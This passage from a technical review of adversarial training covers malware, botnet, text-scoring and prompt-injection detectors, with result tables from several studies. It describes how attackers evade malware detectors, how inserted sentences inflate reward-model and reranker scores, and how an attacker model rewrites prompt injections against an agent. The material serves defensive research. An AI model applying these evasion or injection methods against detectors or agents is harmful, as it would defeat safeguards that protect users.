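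The clearer harm was to the true positive rate, which fell to 91.2%. The mixed detector missed 8.8% of ordinary malware, compared with 3.9% for the original. Most of this drop probably comes from the appending samples, which also did the most harm on their own. Lucas and colleagues suggest that several detectors, each trained on a different attack, might work better together than one mixed detector. That combination would need to be tested separately, because any one detector's alarm would flag the file, so their false alarms would add up.

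They also tested the mixed detector on edits from outside the three families, such as changes to the names and number of a file's sections. It correctly flagged 49% of the altered files on average, compared with 23% for the original MalConv. Some of these edits occasionally break the program, so a few of the evasions may not have been valid. Even so, the mixed detector missed about half of the files altered in unfamiliar ways, so it is far from robust in general.

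### Limits of the test set

All of these success rates come from the same 100 files. If the files were a random sample of malware, an observed rate of 14% would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 9% to 22%. Comparisons between detectors are somewhat more precise because every detector was tested on the same files. The drop from 90% to 13% is far too large to be sampling error, but a gap of one or two points is too small to interpret. Repeating each attack five times reduces the randomness that comes from the attack, but not the randomness that comes from the choice of files.

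The files were also unusual in that all were under 512 kilobytes, none was packed (compressed or scrambled to hide its code), and the original detector had caught every one with high confidence. The main tests applied one family at a time, although Tramèr and Boneh had shown with images that combining two types of change can defeat a network trained on each separately.

Lucas and colleagues found support for the general pattern when they repeated the displacement and in-place training with AvastNet, a network that reads only the first 512 kilobytes of a file. Training again helped most against the attack family used in training and somewhat less against other families. Every attack was more successful against AvastNet than against MalConv, perhaps because the altered bytes made up a larger share of what AvastNet read.

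### Cheaper training

The mixed detector took about 173 days of computing, spread over many machines. In their 2024 paper, Lucas and colleagues replaced the attacks with a faster method called GreedyBlock. It finds the blocks of bytes that most influence the detector's output, overwrites them, and adjusts the new bytes up to ten times to raise the detector's loss. The method skips the slow work of keeping a program intact, so the resulting files would not run.

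An earlier version of GreedyBlock scattered the changed bytes through the file and worked badly. GreedyBlock groups them into one to five solid blocks, which look more like the filler in a displacement attack or the bytes added by an appending attack. It alters one file per batch instead of half the batch, to protect accuracy on ordinary files. Training also uses dropout, which randomly blanks out parts of the input and the network's internal values so that the detector can't rely on a few bytes.

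Lucas and colleagues judged each detector by the most successful of seven attacks: the in-place attack, and the displacement and appending attacks at each of the three size limits. The table shows the most robust detector from each kind of training:

| Training | Success of the strongest attack | True positive rate | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | – |
| In-place | 94% | 96% | 341 days |
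| Displacement | 71% | 93% | 117 days |
| Appending | 80% | 87% | 6 days |
| All three | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
| Scattered bytes (earlier version) | 79% | 76% | 2 days |
| GreedyBlock | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

This measure shows the benefit of varied training attacks much more clearly than the averages do. An attacker can pick whichever attack family works best, and at least one attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against each specialist detector.

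For the GreedyBlock row, Lucas and colleagues trained 375 detectors with different settings, attacked all of them with the same 100 files as before, and reported the best. The highest of 375 scores on so small a test is likely to be partly luck, so the same detector would probably do somewhat worse on new files. Luck alone is unlikely to explain its 16-point lead over mixed training, though. The true positive rate is more reliable because it comes from almost 14,000 malicious files. GreedyBlock training changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the altered bytes from that of dropout.

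Attacking 375 detectors took several months, so Lucas and colleagues looked for quick measurements that predict robustness. These included the smoothness of a detector's gradients and the success of the appending attack, which takes about 5 seconds per file. For detectors not used to build the predictor, predicted and measured robustness correlated strongly (r of at least 0.90). Developers could use these predictions to choose which detectors to test fully.

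### Later malware results

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied a detector that its operators retrain every month to keep up with new malware. The detector converts each program into an image and classifies the image. They used two very different attacks. White-box PGD changes the image's pixels, while MalGuise, a black-box attack, rearranges the program's flow of instructions without changing what the program does.

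Without adversarial training, PGD succeeded 100% of the time and MalGuise 13%. Training on either attack worked well only against that attack. Detectors trained on MalGuise samples still let through every PGD sample. At false positive rates of 1% and 2%, most detectors trained on PGD were no better against MalGuise than the detector without adversarial training, and some were worse. Li and colleagues point to how the attacks change a program, since PGD alters every pixel slightly while MalGuise changes only a few places. Displacement and appending attacks, which did transfer to some extent, both insert blocks of misleading bytes.

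The results on strength also differ from the earlier ones, in which MalConv trained on 1% displacement samples remained robust to 5% attacks. In the new study, the best detector trained on small pixel changes (ε = 2/255) let through 70% of PGD samples with changes four times as large, at a 2% false positive rate. One trained on the larger changes let through 9%. A plausible reason is that a higher displacement limit lets the attack insert more bytes but still draws the instructions from the same range of options, while a higher ε pushes every pixel to values absent from the detector's training data. Kurakin and colleagues found the same problem when they trained an image network at a single alteration size. Training on the larger changes also lowered the true positive rate by 10% to 16%, compared with at most 8% for the smaller ones.

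Too many attack samples again damaged ordinary detection. Li and colleagues first used MalGuise samples made only from the current month's malware. The attack's success fell from 13% to 5%, and the true positive rate stayed within 4% of the original. Adding samples made from older malware reduced the attack's success only to 3%, while the true positive rate dropped by 32% to 44% and the monthly update took 18.4 hours instead of 0.76. In this setup, the attack samples replaced unaltered malware in the training data, so some of the damage may come from the loss of that malware.

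Li and colleagues avoided the counting problem that affected the collapsed MalConv detector by attacking only malware that all nine of their detectors had caught beforehand. Their success rates therefore exclude files that a detector would have missed anyway. But these were the easiest files to detect, and for some months and thresholds there were few of them, with 54 in the smallest group.

The design of the detector can matter as much as the training, so an attack's success rate against one design is a poor guide to its success against another. On the same malware, MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv and 13% of the time against the image-based detector before any adversarial training.

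Results for a related task suggest that adversarial training doesn't have to lower accuracy on unaltered files. *RoMA* (2025) trains a model on altered bytes to attribute malware to its source. Its method was more accurate on unaltered files than MalConv and AvastNet without adversarial training, which were in turn more accurate than the competing adversarially trained models. It also trained fastest of the five adversarial methods, in less than half the time of the next fastest.

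### Swapped words and inserted sentences

Text allows a sharper test of variety, because an attacker can either change existing words or add new ones. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compares both kinds of attack on three kinds of model: retrievers, which search a large collection for passages that match a query; rerankers, which process the best candidates in more detail and put them in order; and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers. Like a detector, each model gives a text a score that an attacker wants to change. The attacker here tries to raise the score, whereas someone evading a detector tries to lower it.

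Three of the test attacks edit existing text. One misspells, repeats or reorders words, one uses gradients to choose replacement words, and one uses a language model to choose replacements that fit the context. Of the other two, one inserts an unrelated sentence, such as an advertisement, and the other inserts the search query.

Tamber and colleagues made training samples by applying a single edit or insertion to each text. In most cases they penalised the model if the altered text x′ scored higher than the original x:

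$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2$$

Here s is the model's score and w sets the strength of the training. If a passage scores 0.60 and its altered version scores 0.75, the penalty is 0.0225w. If the altered version scores 0.55 instead, there is no penalty. They also tried PGD and training on paraphrases. PGD shifts the numbers that represent each word and produces no readable text. Training on paraphrases pushes a text and its paraphrase towards the same score.

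The table shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence into a good text raised its score, for models trained at medium strength:

| Training samples | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 21.1% | 2.33% |
| Misspelled, repeated or reordered words | 29.5% | 23.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided word swaps | 30.2% | 21.8% | 2.04% |
| PGD | 28.2% | 20.1% | 1.99% |
| Paraphrases | 29.6% | 21.1% | 2.23% |
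| Inserted text | 10.2% | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| All except paraphrases | 10.4% | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Training on word edits or PGD attacks changed the rate by at most 3 points, and both kinds of word edit raised it slightly for the reranker. Making the PGD attacks stronger didn't solve the problem. The strongest PGD training still left the retriever's rate at 27.0%, and both the weakest and the strongest raised the reward model's rate to about 4%. Training on insertions cut the rate by two thirds for the retriever and almost to zero for the reranker and the reward model.

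Tamber and colleagues say that insertion exploits weaknesses that the other training methods don't cover well, but they don't test a more detailed explanation. The training penalty suggests one. Training on word swaps teaches the model that replacing part of a text with odd words shouldn't raise its score. An inserted sentence leaves the good passage intact, and the model has never had to learn that extra, irrelevant material should count against a text. PGD doesn't teach this either, since it only shifts the words already there.

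The near-zero rates are also a best case. The test sentences differed from the training sentences but came from the same two collections, web passages and Wikipedia. An attacker who writes insertions in another style might do better.

Transfer in the other direction, from insertion training to word edits, depended on the model. Insertion training made the reranker slightly easier to fool with word edits. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded in 100% of cases, up from 97.9%, and needed fewer edits. Insertion training helped the reward model, even more than PGD did. The next table gives the reward model's results, with the average number of edits in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 edits, the maximum allowed.

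| Training of the reward model | Misspelled, repeated or reordered words | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps that fit the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| Misspelled, repeated or reordered words | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) |
| Inserted text | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) |
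| All except paraphrases | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) |

Combined training gave the best result against the first two attacks and matched insertion training on inserted sentences. As with the malware detectors, a model trained on a single attack sometimes did slightly better against that attack. The reranker trained only on gradient-guided swaps let through 88.3% of them, compared with 94.5% for the combined version. Swaps that fit the context almost always succeeded under every kind of training, none of which included them.

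Unlike the malware detectors, these models lost little or no ordinary performance. Combined training raised the average ranking score from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker. It lowered the reward model's accuracy from 63.3% to 62.9%. The choice of metric may explain part of this contrast, because a ranking score averages over many queries, while a true positive rate at a 0.1% false alarm rate can drop sharply if a few dozen benign files get higher scores.

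The success rates also depend heavily on how extensively the test attack searches. Tamber and colleagues took a retriever with strong training on misspelled, repeated and reordered words and attacked it with those same edits. With up to 128 edits and a narrow search, the attack succeeded 9.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the model without that training. With up to 512 edits and a wider search, it succeeded 78.0% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the model without that training.

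## Whether the training attacks must be realistic

Lucas and colleagues got their most robust malware detector by training on GreedyBlock samples, even though these altered files would not have run. But Tamber and colleagues found that PGD training, which produces no readable text, gave almost no protection against inserted sentences. Unrealistic samples may therefore be a good or a poor substitute for realistic ones. A good substitute would save developers time, because some realistic attacks take thousands of times longer to produce a sample.

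### Feature vectors and real objects

Many detectors work on a summary of the input called a feature vector. DREBIN, a widely used research detector for Android malware, describes each app with a long list of ones and zeros recording whether the app contains particular components, such as permissions or web addresses. An attack on the feature vector only has to change some of these numbers, but a real attacker has to produce a working app, and there may be none that matches the changed vector.

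*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls this difficulty the inverse feature-mapping problem. The conversion from object to vector usually loses information, so many programs can share one vector, while other vectors match no program. Images mostly avoid the problem because an attack can set each pixel independently. *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (Park and Yener, 2020) points out that a program's bytes can't be set this freely.

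Changes to a real object also have side effects. Suppose an attacker wants to add a feature that is common in benign apps. The code behind that feature may need parameters and imported libraries, which add features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues write the vector of the altered object as

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

z is the original object, x is its feature vector, T is the change to the object, and φ converts objects to vectors. δ is the change the attacker wanted, and η contains the side effects. Suppose a malicious app scores 0.65 and the threshold is 0.5. Without side effects, a δ that lowers the score by 0.25 would evade the detector. If the side effects raise the score by 0.15, the modified app scores 0.55 and the detector flags it. Side effects can also help the attacker, and calculating them in advance is usually infeasible.

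Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if a successful attack on the feature vector also exists. A detector that resisted every permitted change to the vector would therefore resist every real attack. This is the best theoretical argument for training on unrealistic samples, since they come from a larger set that includes the realistic ones. In practice, though, developers usually limit how much the vector may change, and real attacks can exceed that limit.

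### Conditions for a realistic attack

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a realistic attack. The attack may use only available transformations, meaning changes the attacker can make automatically to the object itself. It must also preserve the object's function. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so they require the altered program to give the same results as the original on every test in a chosen set.

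The altered object must also look plausible to a person who inspects it, and checking this often takes human judgement. Finally, the alteration must survive preprocessing, such as image compression or the removal of code that never runs. One earlier Android attack added entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components. The app still worked, but a simple check for unused permissions could have undone the attack.

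To meet all four conditions, Pierazzi and colleagues copied pieces of code from benign apps into malicious ones, along with whatever each piece needed to run. They only added code, so the malicious functions stayed intact. Using a dataset of 170,000 apps, they evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker must change more features. Generating an evasive app took a few minutes on average.

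### The cost of realism

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether cheap, unrealistic samples can replace realistic ones in three domains: text, botnet traffic (network connections made by hijacked computers) and Windows malware. In their main comparison, each attack supplied the same number of training samples, and they tested the resulting detectors with realistic attacks. These are the average times per sample:

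| Domain | Attack | Time per sample | Relative to the fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug (unrealistic) | 0.15 seconds | 1 |
| Text | PWWS (realistic) | 0.57 seconds | 3.8 |
| Text | TextFooler (realistic) | 0.7 seconds | 4.7 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD (unrealistic) | 0.12 seconds | 1 |
| Botnet traffic | FENCE (realistic) | 0.95 seconds | 7.9 |
| Malware | PGD (unrealistic) | 0.002 seconds | 1 |
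| Malware | MoEvA2 (unrealistic) | 36 seconds | 18,000 |
| Malware | AIMED (realistic) | 45.3 seconds | 22,650 |

At these speeds, 1,500 malware samples take 3 seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED. MoEvA2 takes nearly as long as AIMED, so giving up realism doesn't always save much time. The table also leaves out engineering work. Standard software libraries include PGD, while malware attacks need an isolated environment for running dangerous files, and someone first has to design the realistic attack.

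### Text

TextFooler and PWWS replace influential words with synonyms, while DeepWordBug swaps characters within such words. Dyrmishi and colleagues class DeepWordBug as unrealistic because the altered text looks wrong and is easy to detect. A proofreading tool filtered out 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug samples but only 7.3% of the TextFooler ones.

They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, with one pass over ordinary text and four over attack samples. The three tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative (Rotten Tomatoes), identify offensive tweets (Tweet Offensive) and sort news by topic (AG News). The last two columns give robust accuracy, the share of attack samples that the model classifies correctly.

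| Dataset | Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered text | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | None | 83.7% | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DeepWordBug | 83.4% | 9.3% | 19.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | TextFooler | 80.5% | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| Tweet Offensive | None | 81.0% | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| Tweet Offensive | DeepWordBug | 77.1% | 19.2% | 28.0% |
| Tweet Offensive | TextFooler | 78.5% | 43.2% | 45.0% |
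| AG News | None | 89.6% | 16.1% | 32.4% |
| AG News | DeepWordBug | 89.8% | 17.3% | 39.9% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 89.9% | 26.1% | 45.7% |

PWWS is the fairer test because no model trained on it. On Tweet Offensive, character-level training raised robust accuracy under PWWS by 9.6 points, and synonym training by 26.5. Across the three datasets, character-level training gave about a third to just over half of the improvement that synonym training did. Dyrmishi and colleagues call the effect on unaltered text negligible, although accuracy on Tweet Offensive fell by 3.9 points after training with DeepWordBug and by 2.6 after training with TextFooler.

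It isn't clear that realism explains the gap. People misspell insults to get them past filters, and their readers understand them, so DeepWordBug samples could be usable on a forum that doesn't correct spelling. TextFooler and PWWS are also both synonym attacks. Given the results in the previous section, we would expect better transfer between them than from character changes to synonyms, regardless of which attacks are realistic. The synonym samples aren't always convincing either. TextFooler can turn a "poorly executed comedy" into a "faintly executed" one, and too many replacements can make a text lose its original meaning.

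Dyrmishi and colleagues also extended DeepWordBug training from 5 passes to 20, which gave the model four times as many samples. Robust accuracy fluctuated but never reached the level of 5-pass TextFooler training on any dataset.

### Botnet traffic

Both botnet attacks follow the detector's gradient to change features such as the number of bytes sent. PGD does this without accounting for how the features depend on one another, whereas FENCE updates the related features after changing one. For example, if a connection sends more packets, its total number of bytes must change too. All of the FENCE samples satisfied the known constraints on the data, and none of the PGD samples did.

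The traffic came from three types of botnet in CTU-13, a standard dataset. In the next table, ROC AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random botnet example higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Botnet | Attack used in training | ROC AUC | Robust accuracy under FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | None | 97.5% | 0% |
| Neris | PGD | 97.3% | 100% |
| Neris | FENCE | 96.6% | 100% |
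| Rbot | None | 63.5% | 84.9% |
| Rbot | PGD | 63.5% | 100% |
| Rbot | FENCE | 59.6% | 100% |
| Virut | None | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Virut | PGD | 78.8% | 100% |
| Virut | FENCE | 71.9% | 100% |

PGD training appears to work as well as FENCE training and harms ordinary detection less. (The paper's discussion gives slightly lower figures than its table, such as 99.7% robust accuracy.) But Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked only botnet traffic, so a detector that flagged every connection would also get 100% robust accuracy. ROC AUC can't rule this out, because it measures how well a detector ranks examples regardless of the threshold, while robust accuracy depends on the threshold.

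The concern is greatest for Rbot, where the detector ranks a botnet example above a benign one only 63.5% of the time. Botnet traffic is also only 0.25% of the Rbot data, compared with 0.74% of the other two sets, so even a 1% false positive rate on Rbot means about four false alarms for every botnet connection. The Neris result is more convincing, since robust accuracy rose from 0% and the detector still ranks examples well. But showing that the gain is real would still require the false positive rate at the threshold used in the attack test.

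### Windows malware

The malware detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used 24,222 features extracted from 17,584 files, half of them malicious. AIMED alters the files themselves. It makes ten changes to a program, runs the result in an isolated environment to check that it still works, and uses a genetic algorithm to develop the more promising versions.

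Three other attacks took less computation and changed only the feature vector. PGD did not account for relations between features. MoEvA2, another genetic algorithm, applied a list of rules about these relations, such as that the features for individual imported functions can't add up to more than the total number of imports. For the third attack, Dyrmishi and colleagues ran MoEvA2 without these rules. Even with the rules, the altered vector may not match any working program.

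| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered files | Robust accuracy under AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 76.3% |
| PGD | 90.6% | 76.8% |
| MoEvA2 | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| MoEvA2 without the rules | 90.7% | 75.4% |
| AIMED | 91.2% | 95.2% |

The test used about 1,070 malicious files, so differences of a point or less are well within sampling error. None of the unrealistic attacks had a measurable effect, and increasing their samples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. MoEvA2 satisfied every listed constraint but was still useless for training, so satisfying some of a domain's constraints does not guarantee a benefit.

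Two features of the design favour AIMED. Random forests have no gradients, so Dyrmishi and colleagues computed the PGD samples on a separate neural network, and some of them may have been poor attacks on the forest. They also tested the AIMED-trained detector only against AIMED, which altered the same 266 features in every sample, so the detector may have learned to recognise that pattern. Testing with a different realistic attack, as they did with PWWS for text, would show how much of the 19-point gain extends to other attacks.

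### Direction, aggressiveness and spread

To explain why unrealistic training helped in some domains and not others, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how the attacks move a sample. Cosine similarity measures whether two attacks move it in the same direction. If u and v are the changes that the two attacks make to the same seed, it is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

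Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the two-feature detector discussed earlier, attack A changes the input by (−0.8, 0) and attack B by (0, −0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0, and training on A did not help against B.

Aggressiveness measures how far an attack moves the sample:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

Here D is distance, x is the seed and x̂ is the attack sample. The nearest neighbour, xⁿⁿ, is the closest original example that the model correctly classifies as the attacker's target class. If the nearest such benign file is 10 units from a malicious seed and the attack moves the seed by 5 units, the attack's aggressiveness is 0.5. Dividing by the distance to the nearest neighbour makes results from different domains easier to compare. For text, which had no fixed feature vector, they used the numbers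 in the model's last internal layer.

| Data | Unrealistic attack | Cosine similarity with the realistic attack | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic | Benefit of unrealistic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | DeepWordBug | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
| Tweet Offensive | DeepWordBug | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Neris | PGD | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Full |
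| Rbot | PGD | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Full |
| Virut | PGD | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Full |
| Malware | PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | None |

The malware case stands out on both measures. PGD and AIMED moved files in directions about 67 degrees apart, and AIMED moved them much further. The realistic samples lay well outside the region that PGD training covered, so the theoretical argument for unrealistic samples didn't apply. AIMED's average distance of 42.26 is probably a poor guide to a typical file, though. The published table lists a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED and 629 for MoEvA2, whose average is 0.02, and the two standard deviations look swapped. If they are, a few extreme files account for much of AIMED's average.

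In the botnet data, PGD and FENCE moved samples in similar directions, and both changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443. Dyrmishi and colleagues also describe the two attacks as similarly aggressive, but FENCE moved samples about four times as far as PGD did on Neris and Virut. The similar directions and the shared feature are therefore more persuasive explanations than similar aggressiveness.

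Direction alone can't predict the benefit. The similarity in direction was 0.92 for Tweet Offensive, where unrealistic training helped only partly, and 0.88 for Neris, where it appeared to help fully. For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues point instead to how widely the samples are spread. DeepWordBug samples clustered in a few dense areas, while TextFooler samples lay all along the boundary between the classes. This would explain why quadrupling the DeepWordBug samples didn't help, because the additional samples fell in areas the model had already learned to handle.

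They measured spread by summing each sample's distance from the centre of its group. TextFooler scored 72% higher than DeepWordBug for positive reviews and about twice as high for offensive tweets, but only 6% higher for inoffensive ones. Because the score is a sum, an attack also scores higher if it produces more successful samples.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic samples don't help at a small scale, generating more of them never will. Their experiments support this up to a fourfold increase. The explanation of what makes a sample useful is a reasonable hypothesis but not yet a reliable rule, because it is based on a handful of datasets in which direction, distance and spread all varied together. Developers who already have some realistic samples could use it as a quick screening test before committing to a full training run.

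### Perturbed embeddings and rewritten text

Text detectors usually convert text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Shifting those numbers takes much less computation than writing new text, but the shifted embedding may not match any possible sentence. *Improving Robustness of Malware Classifiers using Adversarial Strings* (Galovic, Bosansky and Lisy, 2021) shifted the embeddings of the names of files that malware opens or creates, then converted the results back into real strings. Classifiers trained on these strings were significantly more robust than ones trained only on the shifted embeddings, with no large loss of ordinary accuracy.

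*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the two approaches on prompt injections. Its detector examines each sentence that an AI agent is about to read and deletes the ones it flags. It uses the sentence's embedding and a measure of context, which is how much the embedding of the user's request and the whole document changes when the sentence is removed. The embedding model stays fixed, and training adjusts only a small neural network on top of it.

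Adversarial training started from the same trained detector, with malicious samples made in two ways. The embedding method takes one gradient step from a random starting point, can change each number in the embedding by up to 25% of the average size of such numbers, and makes new samples as the detector changes. The rewriting method asks a language model for three rewrites of each malicious instruction in each of seven styles. These rewrites are real text, but they are not optimised against the detector, and the same set is used throughout training. A share α sets how much the attack samples count, as λ does in the training objective, but its values here are mostly far below the usual 0.5.

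Liu and colleagues tested the detectors inside a working agent that used GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive model. The attacker was another language model, which rewrote each injection over six rounds based on the defended agent's responses. An attack succeeded if the agent did what the attacker wanted. The table also shows how many ordinary tasks from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and the harder AgentDyn, the agent completed when it was not under attack.

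| Training samples | α | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Embeddings | 0.001 | 58.3% | 7.6% | 27.3% | 10.7% |
| Rewriting | 0.001 | 58.8% | 8.1% | 27.8% | 10.4% |
| Embeddings | 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| Rewriting | 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
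| Embeddings | 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Rewriting | 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Embeddings | 0.1 | 44.0% | 1.9% | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| Rewriting | 0.1 | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Without any defence, the same kind of attacker succeeded 52.5% of the time on AgentDojo and 35.1% on AgentDyn, so the detector already prevented most of the otherwise successful attacks before adversarial training. Up to α = 0.01, the embedding and rewriting methods stayed within 1.5 points of each other on every measure in the table, so unrealistic samples were about as useful as real text. Above α = 0.01, rewriting stopped more attacks but left fewer tasks completed.

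The lowest attack success rates are misleading for the same reason as the botnet results. With rewriting at α = 0.1, the agent completed no AgentDyn tasks, presumably because the detector deleted too much of what the agent needed to read. At α = 0.01, adversarial training let the agent complete more tasks than a stricter threshold did. Averaged over the three AgentDyn task areas, lowering the original detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 also reduced attack success to 6.9%, but the agent then completed only 18.3% of tasks, compared with 24.7% or 26.1% after adversarial training.

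At α = 0.001, the detectors did worse on AgentDyn than the original α = 0 detector in both respects. Attack samples had almost no weight in that run, so the likely cause is the additional training itself. The original had no extra training, so a version given the same extra passes over ordinary data would have been a better baseline. The benefit of rewriting also varied by task. In banking, rewriting at α = 0.05 reduced attack success from 5.6% to zero without reducing completed tasks. In the GitHub tasks, rewriting at α = 0.01 reduced attack success only from 8.3% to 8.0%, while completed tasks fell from 50% to 40%. Liu and colleagues generated their training data from banking, messaging and travel examples, so the GitHub tasks were less like the training data.

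Embedding shifts may have worked here because the attacker could only reword an instruction. Texts with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings, so training on many small shifts could cover many rewordings. Tamber and colleagues tested PGD training against attacks that add a whole sentence, which is a different kind of change from rewording.

### Differences among realistic attacks

A realistic attack isn't necessarily a good source of training samples. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared two Android attacks that insert code from benign apps, using the same collection of code pieces. One was developed by Pierazzi and colleagues. The other, REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning to choose which pieces to insert and applies what it learns from one app to the next.

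Training on REPLICANT samples reduced the success of both attacks to below 17%. Training on the older attack left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT. Since both attacks could make the same changes, the difference must come from how well they searched. The protection also weakened as McFadden and colleagues gave the attacker more pieces of code than the defender had used in training.

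## Attack samples written by people

Most of the attacks discussed so far are algorithms that search through a set of changes chosen in advance. People can make changes outside that set. Someone trying to get an insult past a filter can switch to sarcasm or an allusion, and can also judge whether the result is still insulting. But people write slowly, cost money, and tend to repeat whatever worked last time.

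### The collection loop

Developers usually collect human attack samples in rounds, each with four steps:

1. A contributor writes an input of the unwanted class, and the detector scores it within moments.
2. If the score falls below the threshold, the contributor submits the input. Otherwise they revise it and try again.
3. Other people check the label, and the developers drop or relabel any input that the checkers reject.
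4. The developers add the confirmed samples to the training data, retrain the detector and give contributors the new version to attack.

Here the checkers assign each sample's label, whereas an automated attack copies it from the seed. The checkers' judgment matters because contributors have a reason to make their inputs look as harmless as possible.

### Offensive and hateful speech

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, ran the loop three times on a detector of offensive messages. The first detector was trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, wrote messages that they thought unacceptable to send to someone they had just met online. They could earn up to five points by getting messages past the detector, with two tries for each point. Each round produced 1,000 attack messages.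 Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 offensive messages from crowdworkers who had no detector to beat.

The average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Of all the messages that workers tried in the third round, the original detector passed 83% and the latest passed 19%, so the scores are unlikely to have fallen because workers became less inventive.

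The next table compares the detectors by F1, which combines the share of offensive messages a detector catches with the share of its flagged messages that are offensive. A perfect detector scores 100.

| Data added to the Wikipedia comments | F1 on Wikipedia comments | F1 on ordinary offensive messages | F1 on attack messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 |
| Three rounds of ordinary messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
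| Three rounds of attack messages | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The zero is by design, because workers could submit only messages that the original detector passed. Ordinary messages became a worse substitute for attack messages with each round. Detectors trained on one, two and three rounds of attack messages scored 71.8, 64.4 and 59.9 on test messages from the latest round, while detectors trained on the same number of ordinary messages scored 51.7, 26.4 and 13.7. The workers' language explains much of this gap. About 18% of the ordinary messages contained profanity, compared with 1% to 3% of the attack messages, which relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world.

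The lower score on Wikipedia comments came from false alarms. The final detector caught more of the offensive comments than the original did (86.1% vs. 81.5%), but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. It therefore raised about two and a half times as many false alarms. This is probably because the harmless messages in the new training data were small talk between strangers, so the detector saw few harmless messages that resembled the subtler attacks.

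Dinan and colleagues then let workers write replies within a conversation and collected another 3,000 attack messages. The average score rose again to 2.89 points, even against the best detector from the earlier rounds, because a reply that is harmless by itself can be cruel in context. Their best model scored 66.4 when it could read the conversation and 59.0 when it could not, a gap that more training samples would not have closed.

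*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger project on hate speech, which collected 41,255 entries over four rounds. The project started with a detector trained on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets. Twenty trained annotators, paid £16 an hour, wrote the new entries over four months. They tried to trick the detector with hateful text that it would pass and harmless text that it would flag. From the second round on, half of the entries were small edits that turned a hateful text into a harmless one or the reverse.

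| Round | Entries | Share that tricked the current detector | Current detector's F1 on round 4 test entries | Agreement between checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7% | 60.9 | – |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3% | 60.9 | 0.815 |
| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8% | 74.8 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7% | 76.0 | 0.52 |

The share of successful tricks is hard to compare between rounds. Annotators wrote the small edits without seeing the detector's response, which probably lowered the share after round 1. They also became more skilled, which would have raised it. The F1 column is more reliable because all four detectors were tested on the same entries, and none had trained on round 4 data.

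By that measure, the first round of attack entries did not help, and the second added 14 points. In the second round, annotators began making the small edits and worked from a list of known weaknesses in hate speech detectors. Vidgen and colleagues also gave these entries much more weight in training, but a detector trained only on the second round's entries, about 8,000 of them, still scored 74.9, as well as one trained on a far larger mixture.

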